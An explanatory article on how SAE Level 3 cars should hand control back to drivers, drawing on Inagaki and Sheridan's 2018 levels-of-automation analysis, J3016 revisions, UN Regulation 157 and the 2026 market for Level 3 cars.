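No available source shows that any of this work reached the people who drafted NHTSA's 2013 levels, though they could have come across it. NHTSA and Volpe belong to the same department, and the 2006 review put a version of Sheridan's scale into one of that department's reports. More than 200 people, including some from six of the department's agencies, attended the roundtable in person or online 13 months before NHTSA published its policy. The Volpe Center does not name the agencies, and attendance would not show that anyone used the work.

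Sheridan's work with Volpe was mostly about whether a person would notice a failure and respond in time. NHTSA's levels don't measure that, so the subject matter doesn't suggest borrowing either.

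## What should a car do when the driver does not take over?

A car at SAE Level 3 should probably keep driving until the driver has taken over, and stop by itself if the driver never does. Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki concluded this in 2018 by applying Sheridan's scale to the request to intervene. Regulators have since required much the same thing, although few Level 3 cars ever reached the public.

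### Why a request can fail

A system at SAE Level 3 relies on the person to notice a request to take over. SAE International calls this being receptive, as opposed to monitoring, and compares it to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without watching for it.

However, noticing the alarm is easier than responding to it. The driver has to look up, understand the traffic, decide what to do and steer. In *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？*, a talk on the purpose of automated driving, Inagaki (2018) calculated that a car at 120 km/h travels 333 meters during a ten-second warning.

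Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator experiment in which 26 people rode in an automated car at 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline for taking over. The median response time after the request was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds when drivers had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Drivers would presumably respond faster if they saw a reason to hurry.

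In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds to deal with an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers who had seven, but generally handled the car worse.

Even professionals can fail to take over safely from automation. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the equipment that measured airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected at 35,000 feet. The pilot sometimes overcorrected, and the aircraft stalled and never recovered. Most car drivers have far less training than an airline pilot, but a car can usually stop, unlike an airliner in flight.

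### Four ways to hand over control

The 2016 edition of J3016 assumed that a system at SAE Level 3 would disengage "an appropriate time" after asking the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded by then, nobody is driving. Inagaki and Sheridan asked whether a different request would avoid this, and they used the LoA scale to generate alternatives.

They graded the system's own disengagement by level of automation (LoA). They ruled out LoA 1 to 3 because those levels don't help when there is only one action to request, and LoA 4 because the driver could ignore the recommendation and do something else. At LoA 7 and above, the system would switch itself off without warning.

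That left LoA 5, LoA 6 and LoA 6.5, a level Inagaki and two colleagues had added to the scale in 1998. At LoA 6.5, a computer announces an action while carrying it out. Inagaki's example is a Japanese train protection system that brakes when a train exceeds its permitted speed.

| Request | What the driver is to do | When the system disengages | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (J3016, 2016) | Resume driving within T seconds | When the driver resumes, or after T seconds | Nobody controls the car |
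| LoA 5 | Resume driving within T seconds | Only once it confirms that the driver is driving | The system keeps control and tries to reach a minimal risk condition |
| LoA 6 | Resume driving within T seconds, or veto | When the driver resumes, or after T seconds without a veto | Nobody controls the car |
| LoA 6.5 | Resume driving at once | Almost immediately | Nobody controls the car |

At LoA 5 the driver approves the handover by starting to drive, and if the driver does nothing, the system stays in control. At LoA 6 the handover goes ahead unless the driver vetoes it. A veto makes the system head for a minimal risk condition, which helps a driver who is awake but doesn't feel able to cope. It doesn't help a driver who is asleep, because that driver can't veto the handover.

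### Comparing the requests

Inagaki and Sheridan compared the four designs by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver performs the fallback, *b* the benefit when the system performs it, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. If *p* is the probability that the driver resumes driving and *v* the probability of a veto, the utilities are:

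- **Baseline:** *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*)
- **LoA 5:** *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)
- **LoA 6:** *ap* + *bv* − *c*(1 − *p* − *v*)
- **LoA 6.5:** *a′p′* − *c*(1 − *p′*)

The prime marks on *a′* and *p′* indicate that both are lower at LoA 6.5, because a driver who gets almost no warning is less likely to respond and likely to drive worse after responding.

Inagaki and Sheridan used only symbols, but invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 5, and 90% of drivers resume driving. Baseline then scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, and LoA 5 scores 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96. If 6% of drivers veto and 4% do nothing at LoA 6, it scores 0.9 + 0.036 − 0.2 = 0.736. If *a′* and *p′* are both 0.7, LoA 6.5 scores 0.49 − 1.5 = −1.01.

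The order doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Subtracting Baseline from LoA 6 leaves (*b* + *c*)*v*, which Inagaki and Sheridan call the value of veto power. Here it is 5.6 × 0.06 = 0.336. Subtracting LoA 6 from LoA 5 leaves (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p* − *v*), or 5.6 × 0.04 = 0.224. This is the value of covering for drivers who neither drive nor veto. Both differences are positive if some drivers veto, some do nothing, and the system's fallback is better than leaving the car uncontrolled. LoA 6.5 comes last because fewer drivers respond and those who do perform worse. The full order is therefore:

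LoA 6.5 < Baseline < LoA 6 < LoA 5

Inagaki and Sheridan describe this as a mathematical proof that SAE Level 3, as J3016 then defined it, may not be a meaningful target. The algebra is correct, but most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that someone or something should always be in control. The proof is mainly useful for showing what the conclusion depends on.

### Braking during the request

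A car could also slow down as soon as it issues the request. The braking might alert the driver to the problem, and it would leave more time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that slowing down makes drivers more likely to resume driving, except at LoA 6.5, where the system disengages too quickly for the braking to make a difference.

With Baseline, each extra driver who responds means one fewer car is left uncontrolled. In the invented example, if braking raises the response rate from 90% to 95%, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

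Braking helps LoA 5 only if *a* is greater than *b*, because the system would have handled the fallback anyway and the extra response replaces *b* with *a*. The score rises only from 0.96 to 0.98. If the system were better than the driver in an emergency, with *b* at 1.2, the score would fall from 1.02 to 1.01. This fits Sheridan's 2012 remark that people should not have control when they have no time to respond.

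The condition covers only how braking affects whether drivers respond. Inagaki and Sheridan note that slowing down could also make the driver's maneuver smoother and a crash less severe. These seem like good reasons to brake in most cases, as long as the traffic behind can react safely. Braking doesn't change the order of the four requests.

### Was a level missing?

LoA 5 was the best request, but it didn't fit SAE Level 3 in the 2016 edition, which made the driver responsible for the fallback. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it didn't fit SAE Level 4 either, because a Level 4 system handles the fallback without anyone being expected to respond. With an LoA 5 request, the driver is expected to respond, and the system handles the fallback only if the driver doesn't. They conclude that a level was missing between SAE Levels 3 and 4.

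Level 4 in the 2014 edition, "High Automation", was such a level. The system would alert the driver several seconds in advance and automatically reach a minimal risk condition if the driver did not resume driving. In 2016 SAE renamed the level "High Driving Automation" and removed the expectation that the driver would respond. In a talk, Inagaki described the two editions as alike in appearance but different in substance.

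As a remedy, Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that SAE either put the old High Automation between SAE Level 3 and SAE Level 4 or redefine SAE Level 3 so that the system performs the fallback when the driver doesn't respond.

The argument for a missing level is weaker than the argument for the LoA 5 request. A car that can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself already has the ability that defines SAE Level 4, even if it prompts the driver first. SAE International's 2021 edition gives the example of a Level 4 car that prompts a person in the driver's seat and stops by itself if nobody is available.

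A car that can stop safely only in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside it, stays at SAE Level 3 in that edition. This leaves little room for another level between Levels 3 and 4. It also means that two Level 3 cars can respond very differently to an unresponsive driver, so someone who might fall asleep can't tell from the level alone what the car would do.

### Would drivers respond less?

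Inagaki and Sheridan assume that drivers are equally likely to respond to the Baseline, LoA 5 and LoA 6 requests, because all three give them the same information and the same time. This may be true the first time a driver gets a request. But after a few months, a driver who knows that the car will stop safely might finish an email before responding.

In the invented example, Baseline would still score lower than LoA 5 even if nobody responded at LoA 5. The system would then perform every fallback, giving LoA 5 a score of 0.6 against Baseline's 0.40. LoA 5 would fall below LoA 6 only if its response rate dropped from 90% to under 34%.

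LoA 5's advantage shrinks if the system's fallback is bad. Suppose the car can only stop in the fast lane at night, and *b* is −2. LoA 5 still beats Baseline at the same response rate, by 0.70 to 0.40, but it loses if its response rate falls below 80%, so a little complacency could cancel the benefit. If a failure leaves the system unable to steer or brake, *b* is no better than −*c*, and LoA 5 has no advantage even when drivers respond equally often.

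The LoA 5 request therefore needs a reliable way to stop the car and a reason for drivers to keep responding. Watching the driver with a camera might help, but Inagaki points out that a driver at SAE Level 3 is allowed to look away from the road, so looking away can't count as a sign of unreadiness. And if the driver does seem unfit just when the system needs them to take over, issuing the request still leaves the problem of what the car should do if they don't.

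### What the rules now require

The 2021 edition of J3016 defines a "failure mitigation strategy", which brings a car to a controlled stop in its path. It applies when the user of a system at SAE Level 3 has not responded for a prolonged period, or when a catastrophic failure has disabled the driving system. According to SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, a chief aim of the revision was to clarify the difference between SAE Level 3 and SAE Level 4.

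This is close to the second remedy, but SAE International classes the strategy as a function of the vehicle, not the driving system. The driver is therefore still formally responsible for the fallback. The distinction seems artificial when the driving system is working, but it makes sense when the system isn't working, because something else then has to stop the car.

The edition also describes a car at SAE Level 3 whose radar fails. The system issues a request for the driver to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. Inagaki and Sheridan analyzed this combination of request and braking.

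Regulators can go further than SAE because their rules are binding. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the system must begin a minimal risk maneuver, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, takes about four seconds and 35 meters. Stopping from 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows, takes about nine seconds and 163 meters.

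In Sheridan's terms this is close to the LoA 5 request, because the system stays on when the driver doesn't respond. In *レベル３における RTI のデザイン*, a short column on designing the request, Inagaki (2018) likewise calls the system's role at LoA 5 equivalent to the minimal risk maneuver that Japan's 2018 safety guideline for automated vehicles requires. These similarities don't show that regulators took the idea from the 2018 paper, and BASt's top class had already included a similar safeguard in 2012.

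### Which cars are on sale?

Private buyers may not be able to order any new car at SAE Level 3 in late 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States in December 2023, but only in California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024). The system worked in conditions such as heavy daytime traffic on certain freeways. Mercedes had temporarily dropped it by January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

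BMW planned to drop its own Level 3 system when it updated the 7 Series in April 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that the system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The replacement is an SAE Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h and comes in a package that costs €1,450 on another BMW model. It can also change lanes once the driver, who has to keep watching the road, approves with a glance, which is LoA 5.

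The reported reasons for the withdrawals were cost, limited usefulness and, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a lack of demand. Nobody cited drivers who failed to take over, so the withdrawals don't confirm Inagaki and Sheridan's argument. The withdrawals and the argument may still be connected, because stopping in a lane is least dangerous in slow traffic, where drivers also gain the least from a system that drives for them.

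China is moving in the other direction, but mostly through trials. It approved its first two models at SAE Level 3 in December 2025, and a pilot fleet of one of them, the Arcfox Alpha S, runs on designated routes. The fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027. BYD is testing at up to 120 km/h, and commercial use could begin in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for SAE Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard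 public* (2026).

Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on that car. Mercedes has turned to a system that King (2026) describes as "Level 2++" in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. J3016 has no such level. The system is at SAE Level 2, so the driver faces the old difficulty of monitoring a machine that rarely fails instead of the difficulty of taking over from one.
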